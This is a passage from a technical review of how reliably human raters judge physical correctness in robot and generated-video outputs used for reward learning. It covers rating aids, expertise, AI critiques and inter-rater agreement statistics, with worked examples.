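Here α controls how consistently the rater picks the higher-scoring clip. S is the total advantage of the actions in a clip. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would usually do in that situation. The rater calculates advantage for the agent they imagine, which may be better or worse than the real one.

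A small example from the paper shows how the choice can reverse. A safe action leads to a result worth 0. A risky action leads to a second decision, where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. If the agent makes the losing choice with probability p, the risky action is worth

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

A rater who thinks p is 0.2 values the risky action at +6 and prefers it, while one who thinks p is 0.7 values it at −4 and prefers the safe action. Both may have watched the same clip, which ends before the agent makes the second decision.

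Dandekar and colleagues used simulated driving to test whether people behave like this. One group first watched the car overtake safely and obey traffic laws. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = 0.015). The difference was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have the more cautious average than the person who saw the safe drive. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

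The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited 259 people but kept only 146 after checks on attention and data quality, then removed eight more at random to leave 46 in each group. They also analysed only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. If the introductory videos changed which answers people felt confident about, this selection could have altered the size of the effect. Everyone judged a car, so the result may not apply to robot arms, which most people have less experience with.

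Neither choice in the driving experiment was physically wrong, but a rater's belief about a robot can still harm training if it is inaccurate. The researchers simulated raters who compared routes across a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, and trained agents that sometimes moved at random. An agent that moved at random half the time earned an average return of −7.4 when the raters knew this and −8.5 when they expected perfect control. The mistaken raters taught the agent to walk too close to the cliffs.

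Accurate beliefs didn't always help, however. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time achieved a return of 3.1 with raters who expected perfect control, compared with 1.5 with raters who knew the correct figure. Underestimating an agent's control could also lower the return. An agent with perfect control achieved 7.9 with raters who expected perfect control, but only 1.7 with raters who expected random moves 30% of the time. Telling raters about a robot's limitations is sensible, but these simulations don't show that it will always improve the result.

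### Human labels and measured outcomes

Robot researchers often treat human labels as the truth when they test reward models, as in the OSCAR comparison with GPT-5. Lee and Wagenmaker do the same in their test set, so it can't be used to measure how often people mistake a loose grip for a firm one.

One part of their work does use an independent standard, the robot's progress as measured by a simulator's software. The team trained reward models on this information, measured the models' errors and used the models to train robots. More accurate reward models produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. This suggests that accuracy matters, but it doesn't show how accurate people are, because the team used no human labels.

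On real robots, rewards from people worked better for training than rewards from the team's own model, which worked better than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. This is indirect evidence that people's labels contain useful information about success, but it doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong. If people also judge the trained robots, they could overlook the same failure during training and in the final test.

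In RoboArena, raters compare two policies without knowing which ones they are, so a policy's reputation can't influence them. They run the policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions and decide for themselves what makes one run better. The project reports that rankings from 612 such comparisons were more accurate than rankings from conventional testing at a single site.

The standard for that claim was an "oracle" ranking from running all seven policies on every task, so the ranking didn't depend on which policies happened to face which tasks. But if the oracle relies on the same kind of human scores, it still contains any error that most raters share, such as favouring smooth movements over firm grips.

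A direct test of the ratings' reliability would measure the outcome of each run independently of the raters. Force sensors could record whether the gripper held the object, and motion tracking could record where the object ended up. Raters would label the usual video without seeing these measurements, and researchers could calculate false acceptance and false rejection rates. To estimate a false acceptance rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, they would need roughly 140 failed runs. Those failures should include slips and near-misses, because raters would look far too reliable if the robot had completely missed the object every time.

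## Effects of expertise, training and rating aids

Developers can try to reduce rating errors by hiring experts, training raters or giving them better tools. Each could make raters more accurate, but it could also just make them more consistent or confident. Most studies measured only one of these outcomes, and few used physical tasks with a known right answer.

### Expert intuition under time pressure

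Physics training doesn't erase people's untaught beliefs about motion. *Impetus Beliefs as Default Heuristics* (Kozhevnikov and Hegarty, 2001) compared people's explanations of motion with a less deliberate measure, their memory of where a moving object disappeared. People tend to remember the object as having travelled further than it did, and the size of the shift suggests how they expected it to move. Physics experts explained the motion correctly when asked, but their remembered positions still fitted the impetus theory, as novices' did.

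In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) found something similar with written statements. They asked college students to judge as quickly as possible whether scientific statements were true. The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted (the Earth goes round the Sun) than when the two agreed (the Moon goes round the Earth). These students were not physicists and the statements covered many fields, so the study is weaker evidence about experts than Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's.

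Neither experiment involved rating AI outputs, but raters often have to work fast. The IntPhys 2019 raters spent about ten seconds on each clip. A physicist who would reject a wrong path after writing down the equation of motion might accept it in ten seconds, so a developer who pays physicists per clip, which encourages speed, may lose part of the benefit of their expertise. Researchers could measure this loss by having physicists rate the same clips with and without a time limit.

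### Knowing the answer

Expertise clearly helps when raters have time and the question is hard. The best-known figures come from GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which guessing would score 25%. The experts held or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field. The non-experts had similar qualifications in another field, could search the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on a question.

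| Field | Experts | Skilled non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Chemistry | 72.0% | 31.4% |
| Biology | 66.7% | 43.2% |

The non-experts did only slightly better than chance in physics, even with web access and extra time. But the physicists also got more than four in ten questions wrong.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein's team chose the Diamond questions partly because the experts answered them correctly, which would raise any expert's score, so the model's score is only loosely comparable with those in the table.

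Even so, an expert who disagrees with such a model can no longer assume that the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time, an expert working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the model is right on 19.2% of questions (0.96 × 0.20), and only the expert is right on 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model about six times out of seven. An expert who rejects every answer that differs from their own would mostly reject correct answers.

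### Finding the error in a solution

An expert can judge a solution without solving the problem first, but finding the error is a separate skill. Suppose a 10-gram bullet travelling at 300 metres per second lodges in a hanging block, and the two together weigh 1 kilogram. Momentum is conserved, so they move off at 3 metres per second and swing up by v²/(2g), or 0.46 metres. A flawed solution might assume that all of the bullet's kinetic energy goes into the swing, and conclude that the block rises 46 metres. A rater can reject that height as absurd without knowing that 99% of the energy went into heat and damage during the collision.

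The same mistake is much harder to notice when a ball of clay moving at 3 metres per second sticks to a hanging ball of equal mass. The two balls rise 11 centimetres together, but the flawed method gives 23. Both heights are believable, so the rater has to find the bad step.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured the two abilities separately in *FindTheFlaws*. They collected correct and flawed solutions in several fields, along with experts' descriptions of the errors. For some fields, other experts then judged the same material, and a language model decided whether these experts had named the recorded error.

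| Material | Correct items accepted | Flawed items rejected | Recorded error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers to medical questions | 92% | 44% | 34% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 96% | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban, a constructed language | 99% | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether computer code works | 93% | 92% | 60% |

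The surgery row shows a majority vote of three clinicians, and the others show individual experts. The clinicians in the first row had a false acceptance rate of 56%, although the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. In law and programming, experts usually noticed that something was wrong but often named a different problem from the recorded one. Some of those mismatches may be two reasonable descriptions of the same fault.

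Experts had the most trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict about code for a bad reason. They named the recorded flaw in only 26% of these arguments, and in most cases only one of the two original programmers had seen any flaw. Raters face the same problem when a physics explanation reaches the correct final answer through a faulty derivation.

The collection includes physics problems but has no human baseline for them, because more experts would have cost too much. Twenty specialists, most with doctorates, checked the GPQA solutions and edited the flawed ones so that they would still fool a non-expert with a calculator and web access. As a substitute for a human baseline, the team gave a language model the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asked it to find the first error. The model agreed with the specialists on 74% of the GPQA solutions and 93% of those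 from TheoremQA, a set of mathematics, science and finance problems. It is unclear which model was used, because the paper names one in the text and another in a figure caption.

Given the 74%, people might also disagree about where a derivation first goes wrong, even when they know the right answer. One physicist might mark a misleading but technically true statement in step 3 as the first error, while another might mark the false equation in step 5. A developer who asks raters to mark the faulty step would need a rule for such cases.

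### Differences between physics graders

Graders can also agree on an error but disagree about how much it matters. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an exam-style question on electric fields. The solution used 0.16 metres for the distance between two plates instead of the 0.15 given in the question. A human marker gave it 1 out of 5, reasoning that the slip invalidated the field and the acceleration calculated from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as a minor numerical error and gave it 4.

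For a given voltage V, the field between the plates is V/d, so the slip makes both the field and the acceleration about 6% too small. An automatic check with a 5% tolerance would reject the answer, while a teacher who gives credit for method would accept most of the solution. If a developer turned these marks into pass-or-fail labels with a cut-off at 3, the same solution would pass or fail depending on who marked it.

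Donaldson and colleagues use this case to argue that human marking can vary a lot, because another person might have applied different criteria. But the case compares one person with one model, and the paper doesn't report how much two human markers differ. It does show which kinds of solution lead to disagreement. For fully correct handwritten solutions, most of the models gave nearly the same marks as the human. When a solution to a relativity problem simply left out a required change of reference frame, every model awarded the same 7 marks out of 13. The largest differences came from electromagnetism, where an early mistake carries through the later steps.

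The missing comparison between human markers also makes the paper's best result hard to judge. Gemini 3.0 Pro's marks differed from the human marks by 7.6 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest relying on AI grading once such differences are about as large as those between independent human markers, but the paper doesn't give that figure, which could be 3 points or 15.

This study gives mixed evidence on whether a mark scheme, the usual remedy for differences between graders, makes grading more reliable. The paper reports that AI graders became much less reliable without one, but of the six earlier models it tested, four gave marks that correlated more strongly with human marks without the scheme. One possible explanation is that the models, which graded three long solutions at once, handled the scheme's extra text badly. People may respond differently, but a developer would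 do well to test a mark scheme before assuming it helps.

### Warnings and training

In Recchia and colleagues' medical study, a warning about the model's accuracy changed one expert's judgements. Clinicians could see GPT-4's long answer to each question as they answered it, and could look things up online. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. After the first 149 questions, the researchers told them that the model was right on only about 20% of questions in the set.

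One clinician answered every question. After the warning, this clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% of questions to 58%, while agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other nine clinicians split the questions among themselves, and as a group they agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of questions both before and after the warning.

The warning may have improved the first clinician's accuracy, though practice or a different mix of questions could also explain the improvement. It had no visible effect on the others. If a fifth of the model's answers in the second batch were right, the first clinician still gave the same wrong answer as the model on at least 38% of the questions.

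Other training aims to change how raters express a preference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that every training algorithm relies on an assumed rule for how people choose between two clips. If people follow a different rule, the algorithm's inferences from their choices will be wrong.

Two common rules for deciding which of two clips is better can give opposite answers. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per second and gains 10 for putting a bottle in a carrier. In clip A, it starts ten seconds away from finishing and spends three seconds moving straight towards the carrier. In clip B, it starts one second away, hesitates for two seconds and then inserts the bottle. One rule adds up the points in each clip, which gives −3 for A and +7 for B, so B is better. The other rule compares regret, which is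 how many points the robot fell short of the best it could have done from where it started. Regret is 0 for A and 2 for B, so A is better.

A rater who chooses A because the robot wasted no time is making a sensible choice. But an algorithm built on the assumption that people add up points will assign a higher value to moving towards the carrier than to inserting the bottle.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people's choices to match a chosen rule. They showed people the quantities the rule uses, trained people to apply it, or reworded the question. All three had statistically significant effects on how well people's choices matched the rule.

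One objection is that this changes what the ratings measure. A trained rater might suppress a real concern, such as a risky grip, because the rule doesn't cover it. The researchers reply that they try to change only how people turn their preferences into choices. That defence is reasonable for the two bottle clips, where both raters want the bottle in the carrier. It is weaker when people don't yet know what they want from a robot, because they may then take their criterion from the training.

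Showing people the quantities also has a practical limit, because calculating them requires knowing the reward function, which the developer is still trying to learn in ordinary training. These methods don't correct misperceptions either. A rater who mistakes a hand in front of a bottle for a grasp will apply the trained rule to an event that didn't happen.

### Showing more of a robot's run

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, tried to help raters notice such details. They first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of simulated runs in which a robot arm moved a can from one table to another. The participants, mostly new to robotics, averaged about 26 seconds per pair and then talked through recordings of their sessions.

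One participant hadn't noticed the can bumping the table. Others didn't know how long a typical path was, so they couldn't tell whether a given run was efficient. Some changed their criteria partway through. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, because it wouldn't be able to pick it up again. He gave this less weight after seeing the robot push a can down and grab it anyway, so his earlier and later ratings would follow different standards.

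All 12 participants preferred the front view to the other camera angles. But the researchers found that other views showed collisions best, and that a view from above best showed how close the can came to the table's edge. The view raters prefer may therefore not be the one that reveals the most errors.

The interface that the team built, FARPLS, places two runs side by side and adds buttons that replay important moments, such as collisions, the pick-up and the release. It also draws a chart of the most unusual feature of each run. To find that feature, it calculates

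z = (x − μ) / σ

for each one, where x is the run's value, μ is the average over all runs and σ is the standard deviation. It then displays the feature with the largest z, ignoring the sign. The system also begins with pairs from very different groups of runs, so that raters see the range of behaviour early. Every so often it repeats an old pair and either praises the rater for giving the same answer or suggests a break.

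In the main experiment, 42 people each compared 105 pairs using either FARPLS or a conventional interface. Those who used FARPLS were more consistent and took longer per pair, without a significant increase in mental workload. They also said it was easier to settle on criteria and notice details. The experiment tested FARPLS as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the charts from that of the reminders.

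Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. A rater who picks the better run 80% of the time, with random mistakes, will repeat their choice on only 68% of repeated pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). A rater who always prefers the faster run, even when it hits other cans, will repeat every choice.

FARPLS could even encourage such habits, because the chart draws attention to what is statistically unusual, which may not be what matters most. If a run's path length is three standard deviations above average and its contact force is two above, the chart shows the path length, even though the force may be more dangerous.

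Some of the measurements are also crude. FARPLS estimates power use by adding up how far the joints rotate, so an arm holding a heavy object motionless appears to use no power. It measures jerkiness by adding up the size of the acceleration at every recorded moment, which penalises long runs. At 20 recordings per second, an eight-second run with an average acceleration of 0.5 scores 80, while a four-second run with an average of 0.8 scores 64, so the second run is rated smoother despite its higher average acceleration.

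All 636 runs in the dataset succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show whether these aids help people recognise a failed grasp. The obvious next test is to include failures and count how many each group of raters accepts. The simulator already records every contact, so researchers could check the raters' answers against those records.

### Showing a reference video first

Another aid is a reference video that shows raters an example of correct motion. For *PhysInOne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 153,810 simulated scenes covering 71 everyday physical phenomena, from pendulums to spreading liquids. They used some of the videos to further train existing video generators. People then watched a reference video before rating the physical plausibility of the generated videos.

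A reference video could help raters spot errors that are hard to judge from memory, such as a ball that falls 20% too slowly. It could also make raters too strict. A rater who has just watched a vase break into five pieces may mark down an equally valid video in which it breaks into fifty.

Zhou and colleagues also compared each generated video with its reference automatically, using a measure called physical motion fidelity. The measure uses a Fourier transform to break both videos into frequencies and compares the energy at each frequency. They state that human ratings correlate highly with this measure, but the correlation across the ten generator versions they list works out at only 0.49.

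The two scores disagree mainly across different generators. Among the four versions of one generator, Wan2.2, their correlation is 0.99, and both rose sharply after the most thorough form of extra training.

| Generator | Motion fidelity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| SVD, original | 2.75 | 6.09 |
| SVD, fully retrained | 3.15 | 6.08 |
| CogVideoX, original | 2.88 | 2.98 |
| Wan2.2, original | 2.04 | 2.26 |
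| Wan2.2, fully retrained | 2.98 | 5.95 |

CogVideoX scored slightly higher than the original SVD on the automatic measure of motion fidelity, but its human rating was less than half of SVD's. Retraining SVD improved its motion fidelity but left its human rating unchanged. Perhaps raters responded to visual quality even though they had just seen the reference, or saw violations that the automatic measure missed.

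The second explanation is plausible because the measure isn't ground truth either. The energy at each frequency leaves out phase, which carries much of the information about where and when things happen. A video in which a ball bounces slightly before it reaches the floor could score well. To learn whether the reference helped, researchers would need ratings of the same videos from people who hadn't seen the reference, and violations confirmed by simulation.

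### Critiques written by AI

A language model can also point out possible errors for the rater to check. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that people working with a critic model reported fewer imaginary bugs in computer code than the model did alone. A reader can check a summary against its source and a programmer can run the code, but a rater who can't follow a physics derivation has no similar way to check a critique of it.

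In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people worked faster with a model's explanations than with search results, and about as accurately overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. The clinicians' agreement with GPT-4 may also reflect over-reliance, but no group answered the same questions without seeing the model's reasoning, so hard questions could have led the clinicians and the model to the same wrong answers independently.

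False alarms are a particular risk in science. In Recchia and colleagues' tests on the GPQA solutions, o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but also 45% of the correct ones. It identified the recorded first error in 62% of the flawed solutions, so it rejected some of them with a critique that pointed to the wrong place.

Suppose a rater follows this model's verdict on 1,000 solutions, 900 of them correct. The rater would reject about 400 correct solutions and 96 flawed ones, so about four out of five rejections would be mistaken. Overall accuracy would be about 60%, compared with 90% for accepting everything. But only four of the roughly 500 accepted solutions would be flawed. A developer who needs a small, clean set of good examples might find that acceptable, but the rejected solutions would be a very poor set of examples of bad physics because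 most of them would be correct.

Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms, and a rater who checks each objection would do better than one who accepts them all. The false alarm rate also depends on the material. On TheoremQA problems, the same model rejected 99% of flawed solutions and only 23% of correct ones.

A useful trial would have physics raters judge both correct and flawed solutions, with no critique, a correct critique or a wrong one assigned at random. Raters should also name the error in each solution they reject.

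## Agreement between raters and what it leaves out

Most rating studies have no ground truth to compare ratings with, so they report how closely raters agree with each other. This is easy to measure because it only takes two people judging the same output. But raters can agree on a wrong answer, and the agreement score they publish also depends on the formula, the number of raters and the mix of outputs the raters saw.

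### Ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over every pair. Percentage agreement can be misleadingly high because raters can agree by luck. If two raters each pass 90% of clips at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when two raters sort the same outputs into categories such as pass and fail:

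κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 clips and agree on 80. If each passes half the clips, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.60. If each passes 80 clips, P_e is 0.68 and kappa is 0.38. The raters disagree equally often in both cases, but kappa is lower when one answer dominates.

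Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for any fixed number of raters per output, and the raters can be different people each time. P_o is then the average agreement between pairs of ratings of the same output. P_e is Σp_k², where p_k is the share of all answers that fall in category k. (The Brennan–Prediger coefficient from the robot-plan comparison instead assumes that every answer is equally likely by chance.)

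Both kappas treat every mismatch as equally bad, which makes little sense on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. Squared differences suit numerical scales, and they count a 1 against a 5 as sixteen times the disagreement of a 4 against a 5. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing.

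The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores too. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. One common version, for a single rater, is:

ICC(2,1) = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_error)

Here σ²_items is the variance between outputs, σ²_raters is the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and σ²_error is everything else. When researchers average the scores of k raters, the last two terms shrink:

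ICC(2,k) = σ²_items / (σ²_items + (σ²_raters + σ²_error)/k)

If the outputs contribute a variance of 1 and the raters and error together contribute another 1, a single rater has an ICC of 0.5 and the average of three raters has an ICC of 0.75. No individual rater has improved. One can convert the panel's figure back with:

ICC for one rater = ICC_k / (k − (k − 1)·ICC_k)

In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) had students score generated videos from 1 to 5. They reported an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.773 for physics, which they describe as excellent. That figure is for the average of three students' scores, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.53 for a single student. The lower figure is more relevant to most of their data, because the finished dataset has 780 scores for 195 videos, one per video on each of four scales.

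### Working back from a published kappa

A kappa is easier to interpret alongside the raw agreement, because the two together reveal how the answers split. *PHYPROBE* (2026) presents an automatic scorer for physical violations in video. Some of its training data ranks faulty generated videos by a formula based on the size, position and duration of the visible errors. To check that formula, four non-experts compared the same 85 pairs of videos. Their average pairwise agreement was 77.5% and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives the chance agreement:

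P_e = (P_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.775 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.61

If two raters agree 61% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their answers must have split roughly 73 to 27, since p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61, where p is the share of raters who gave the more common answer.

The four raters sided with the formula 73.8% of the time on average. The most likely explanation for this uneven split is that the researchers recorded each answer as siding with the formula or against it, although this isn't stated in the paper. If they had recorded "left video" or "right video" and shuffled the order, the split would have been close to even, chance agreement would have been near 50%, and the same judgements would have given a kappa of about 0.55.

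The paper's other counts fit the 77.5%. All four raters agreed on 51 pairs, three agreed on 21, and they split evenly on 13. If every pair has one right answer, at least one rater was wrong on each of the 21 pairs and exactly two were wrong on each of the 13. That makes at least 47 wrong answers out of 340, or 14%. The true number could be much higher, because these counts don't show whether the unanimous answers were right.

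### Agreement on physics in recent video studies

*MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected a larger set of ratings. Raters gave one named object in each video separate scores for whether it kept its shape and identity, whether its path was smooth, and whether its motion was physically plausible. The table compares the results with those of the other two studies.

| Study and material | Raters | Scale | Agreement |
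|---|---|---|---|
| *PHYPROBE*, 85 pairs of faulty videos | 4 non-experts, all rating every pair | Choice of two | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
| *PHYPROBE*, 30 pairs of videos | 4 non-experts, all rating every pair | Choice of two | Fleiss' kappa 0.15 |
| Pothiraj and colleagues, 50 videos | 6 students, three per video | 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha: actions 0.64, objects 0.59, physics 0.54 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 6,879 videos | 21 trained raters, three per video | 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha: object consistency 0.80, physical plausibility 0.74, smooth motion 0.68 |

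The kappas and alphas are not on a common scale, so the table can't show which study had the most reliable raters. The two *PHYPROBE* results are easier to compare. In the 30-pair test, raters chose which of two numerical gaps better matched the difference in severity between two videos. Their answers split 73 to 27, almost the same as in the other test, so chance agreement was again about 61%. A kappa of 0.148 implies that they agreed about 67% of the time. People may find it harder to judge how much worse one video is than to say which is worse, although 30 pairs is a small sample.

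Even the two alphas for physics, 0.54 and 0.74, are hard to compare. Zhan and colleagues included 1,166 real videos. In their test set, real videos averaged 4.8 for physical plausibility, while the averages for the nine generators ranged from 1.8 to 3.5. A wide spread of quality raises the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) and therefore alpha, even if raters disagree just as much about each video. For example, if the observed disagreement (D_o) is 0.5, alpha is 0.55 when D_e is 1.1 and 0.75 when D_e is 2. Zhan's raters had also trained on reference examples and passed a trial, and they had to watch only one object.

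Physics was the least agreed quality for Pothiraj and colleagues, on both alpha and the ICC. They report that scores became more opinionated when a video broke physical laws. Their instructions suggest why. One example gives a video 3 out of 5 for physics because the balls move unnaturally but the rest of the scene is plausible. Another rater could reasonably think that the balls matter most and give it a 1. (The paper's account of this test contains a slip, since six students who rated eight or nine videos each would have produced about 50 sets of scores and not the 150 it reports.)

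In Zhan's study, raters agreed least about smooth motion, and agreement about physical plausibility was in the middle of the three qualities. The paper doesn't explain the order. With one study on each side, it is too early to say that physics is inherently harder to agree on than other qualities.

It is also unclear how much of this agreement is about physics. *PHYPROBE* points out that physical violations often appear together with visual flaws, so raters may respond to overall quality. In Pothiraj's data, physics scores correlated at 0.85 with overall scores, compared with 0.44 for object scores. The team concludes that physics weighs most heavily in people's overall judgements. But a poor general impression could also lower the physics score, in which case some of the agreement on physics would be agreement on quality.

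Raters who give similar scores may still notice different faults. Zhan's raters also picked the causes of each failure from a list of 12. The overlap between two raters' picks, measured as the number of causes both picked divided by the number at least one picked, averaged 0.61. The dataset includes only the causes that all three raters picked. If each rater has a 70% chance of noticing a subtle fault, and they notice independently, all three will pick it 34% of the time. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent.

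### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

Suppose that of 100 clips, 50 are physically right and 50 are wrong. Two raters both pass all the right clips and the same 20 wrong ones, and fail the other 30. They never disagree, so their kappa is 1, but each rater's accuracy is 80% and false acceptance rate is 40%.

Now suppose two other raters also rate 80% of clips correctly, but make their mistakes independently, on right and wrong clips alike. They agree on 68% of clips, and their kappa is 0.36. Choosing by kappa would favor the first pair, although all four raters are equally accurate. The second pair is more useful, because their disagreements show which clips need a closer look.

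People who rate human motion may agree with one another without judging the physics accurately. All ten raters made the same choice on 82% of questions, yet the PP-Motion paper found that a model trained on such choices tracked simulated physics only weakly.

### When voting helps

Majority voting improves accuracy when raters make different mistakes. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach a right majority with probability:

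0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote of five independent raters, each right 70% of the time, is right 84% of the time. Voting can't remove mistakes that all raters share, and most real panels probably make both shared and independent mistakes. The middle row below assumes that all raters misjudge the same 20% of clips and are independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest, which again makes each rater right 70% of the time overall.

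| Mistakes | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 78% | 84% | 58% |
| Partly shared | 70% | 77% | 79% | 83% |
| Fully shared | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

In the middle row, no number of votes can raise accuracy above 80%. The last column also shows that, for raters of equal accuracy, voting helps least where agreement is highest. In the case with 83% agreement, even a majority vote of five raters is wrong on about a fifth of the clips, though a developer might take that agreement to mean that nearly all the labels are right.

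The rule for combining votes affects which errors remain. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests whether events in generated video continue while something hides them, such as water filling a cup behind a piece of cardboard. Its automatic judge accepts that an event continued only if all three votes are yes. Suppose each vote has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong video and a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority reduces the share of wrong videos accepted from 22% to 3%, but also reduces the share of right videos accepted from 97% to 73%. These figures assume independent votes, but the paper's votes all come from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may misread a video the same way each time.

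Requiring several separate verdicts has a similar effect. In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that generate video and sound together. Three of their ten trained raters judged each clip against a list of yes-or-no statements, such as that a ringing clock gets quieter when someone shuts it in a padded box. A majority vote decided each statement, and a clip passed on physics only if all its physics statements passed. The prompts have 8.6 statements on average, perhaps five of them about physics. If each majority verdict is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a clip with no physical errors will pass all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

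### Estimating rater quality without an answer key

Statistical models can do better than a simple vote by giving more weight to better raters. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It assumes that each clip has an unobserved true label and that each rater has their own error rates. For pass-or-fail ratings, these are a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate.

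The calculation often starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. It estimates each rater's error rates from how often they depart from that vote. Next, it recalculates the probability of each label with those error rates, and it repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Suppose it has found one rater who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. The better rater fails a clip and the other two pass it. If half of all clips are good, the odds that this one is good are:

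(0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25

That is a probability of 20%, so the method overrules the majority.

It may seem impossible to learn how accurate people are without knowing the right answers, but the pattern of agreement contains the information. Take three raters whose mistakes are independent and equally likely on good and bad clips. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first two and A₁₂ is how often they agree, then:

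2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Each pair of raters gives one such equation, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of clips, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. If all three raters do better than guessing, rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for rater 2 and 60% for rater 3.

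This calculation gives wrong results when raters share errors. Suppose raters A and B follow the same faulty rule, so they agree on every clip and are right 70% of the time. Rater C is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them, so C agrees with each of them on 66% of clips. The equations then give accuracies of 100% for A and B and 66% for C. The method would overrule C, the best rater, and assign more confidence to the result than a simple vote would. In a physics panel, C might be the only person who knows that a ball dropped by a walker keeps moving forward as it falls.

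Psychometric models, which come from educational testing, deal with differences in strictness. A simple version for pass-or-fail ratings is:

P(rater j passes clip i) = σ(q_i − s_j)

where q_i is the clip's quality, s_j is the rater's strictness and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip with a quality of 1 passes 88% of the time with a lenient rater whose strictness is −1, but only 50% of the time with a strict one at +1. Fitting the model to many ratings separates the two effects, so a clip doesn't suffer for having drawn a strict rater. This works only if raters have enough clips in common. Otherwise, a strict rater looks the same as a lenient one who happened to receive bad clips.

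This kind of model can't detect strictness that all raters share. Subtracting 1 from every q and every s leaves each prediction unchanged, so the model can't distinguish raters who are too lenient about physics from fair raters who saw better videos. If all raters accept balls that fall too slowly, the model assigns those clips a high quality.

The remedy is to mix in clips with a known answer, such as simulated scenes that break one physical law, and compare raters' agreement on those clips with their accuracy. However, the clips only test whether raters notice the kinds of error they contain, so a panel that catches every vanishing ball may still miss one moving at the wrong speed.

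### One rater over time

A rater can also disagree with their own earlier answers. Repeating some clips without telling the rater measures how often this happens and helps separate careless slips from firm misconceptions. Suppose a rater changes their verdict on 10% of repeated clips. If each verdict has the same small chance q of a slip, then 2q(1 − q) = 0.10, and q is about 5%. If the same rater is wrong on 20% of clips with known answers, they must hold a stable wrong opinion about roughly 16% of the clips, and asking them again would not correct it.

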